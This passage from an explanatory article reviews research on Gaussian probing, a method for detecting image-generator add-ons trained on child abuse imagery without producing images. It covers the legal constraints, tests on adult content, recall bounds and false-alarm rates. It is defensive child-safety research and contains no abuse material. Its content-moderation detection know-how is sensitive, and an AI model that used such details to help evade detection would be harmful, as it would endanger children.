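*H*(Δ) − *H*(0) ≈ *J* × Δ

where *J* measures how strongly the activity responds to each weight. Changes with little effect on the model therefore have little effect on the measurement.

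Legal constraints shaped the method. An earlier image-free technique needed sample images of the target concept, which would be unlawful here. Other researchers adjust their inputs to make a classifier more accurate, but Suriyakumar and colleagues avoided doing so because the search might find inputs that would generate abuse images, and running the search could count as intent. Averaging may also help legally, because US law treats stored data as a visual depiction if someone can convert it into an image, and an average over hundreds of noise samples is far from any single picture. An auditor would still need a lawyer to confirm that this is enough.

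### Does it detect content or something else?

The researchers first tested the method on lawful material. They trained about 1,000 add-ons on ordinary images and another 1,000 on adult pornography, using three base models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0 and FLUX.1-dev. Both Gaussian probing and a classifier that used compressed versions of the weights could distinguish the two groups. On add-ons trained on unfamiliar image collections, the weights classifier did better than Gaussian probing for two of the three models.

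That advantage may be misleading. The weights classifier could also distinguish add-ons trained on two different collections of ordinary images, which suggests that it had learned to recognize particular collections rather than sexual content. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, Gaussian probing was good at separating ordinary from sexual content but near chance at telling the two ordinary collections apart, as an auditor would want. On SDXL, it seemed to detect both sexual content and differences between collections.

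A second test used about 1,000 SDXL add-ons from CivitAI. Those trained on sexual content tended to change the weights more, and a classifier that looked only at the size of the changes did about as well as the full weights classifier. The researchers then rescaled the add-ons so that every layer's changes had the same overall size, and retested the classifiers without retraining them. The weights classifier's chance of ranking a random sexual add-on above a random ordinary one fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943. Guessing would score 0.5.

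This is good evidence against one shortcut, but the test covered only one kind of manipulation and used adult content. Suriyakumar and colleagues call for research into other manipulations and ask people who find weaknesses to report them privately first.

### What 18 out of 18 proves

For the main test, authorized organizations gave the researchers access to add-ons specialized for child abuse images. The researchers never possessed the add-ons or any abuse images, and they withheld details of the arrangement to prevent misuse. They compared these add-ons with about 1,000 ordinary and adult ones from CivitAI. Gaussian probing identified every specialized add-on (100 percent recall).

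| Base model | Specialized add-ons, all detected | Noise samples per add-on | Lower bound on recall (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 512 | 85% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 512 | 92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 4 | 96% |

The last column applies the reasoning behind the rule of three. A classifier with a true recall of 85 percent would detect all 18 add-ons about 5 percent of the time, because 0.85^18 is about 0.05.

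Even these bounds assume that the add-ons are independent random examples of what offenders make. Nobody has a full list to sample from, and one person may have made several of the 18 from similar images. If the 18 carried only as much information as six independent add-ons, the lower bound would be 61 percent. The researchers present the results as evidence that the categories can be separated in their data, and do not claim near-perfect detection in real use.

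The false alarm rates are less clear. The paper's text gives the highest rates for FLUX.1-dev, where the classifier wrongly flagged 4.21 percent of ordinary add-ons and flagged 1.90 percent of adult ones. A figure caption instead gives 2 to 4 percent for adult add-ons across the three models, and under 1 percent for ordinary ones on the two Stable Diffusion models. These figures could be consistent if 1.90 was rounded up and the classifier flagged more adult add-ons for the other models, but the researchers don't explain the difference. They suspect that some flagged adult add-ons were trained on abuse images, which would make the true false alarm rate lower.

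On a large platform, these false alarm rates could make most flags wrong. Suppose a platform screens 200,000 add-ons a month, of which 100 are specialized for abuse images, and the classifier catches all 100. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it would also flag about 2,000 harmless add-ons, so only about 5 percent of flags would be correct. With a rate of 4 percent, only about 1 percent of flags would be correct. Since the platform couldn't lawfully generate images to check a flag, it could instead hold back the add-on, look at its description and sample pictures, and refer suspicious cases to an authorized organization.

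Unlike a query audit, Gaussian probing estimates whether someone trained an add-on directly on abuse images. A positive result doesn't prove that the add-on has produced any. An add-on that passes may still be dangerous, because a user can combine it with others or attach it to a base model that can already generate such images.

It is unclear whether a similar method could work on a general model. The classifier learns from labeled examples of both kinds, and add-ons are small and plentiful enough to supply those examples. For general models, an auditor would need some models known to be able to produce abuse images and others known to be unable to. The most direct way to label the models would be to try to make the images.
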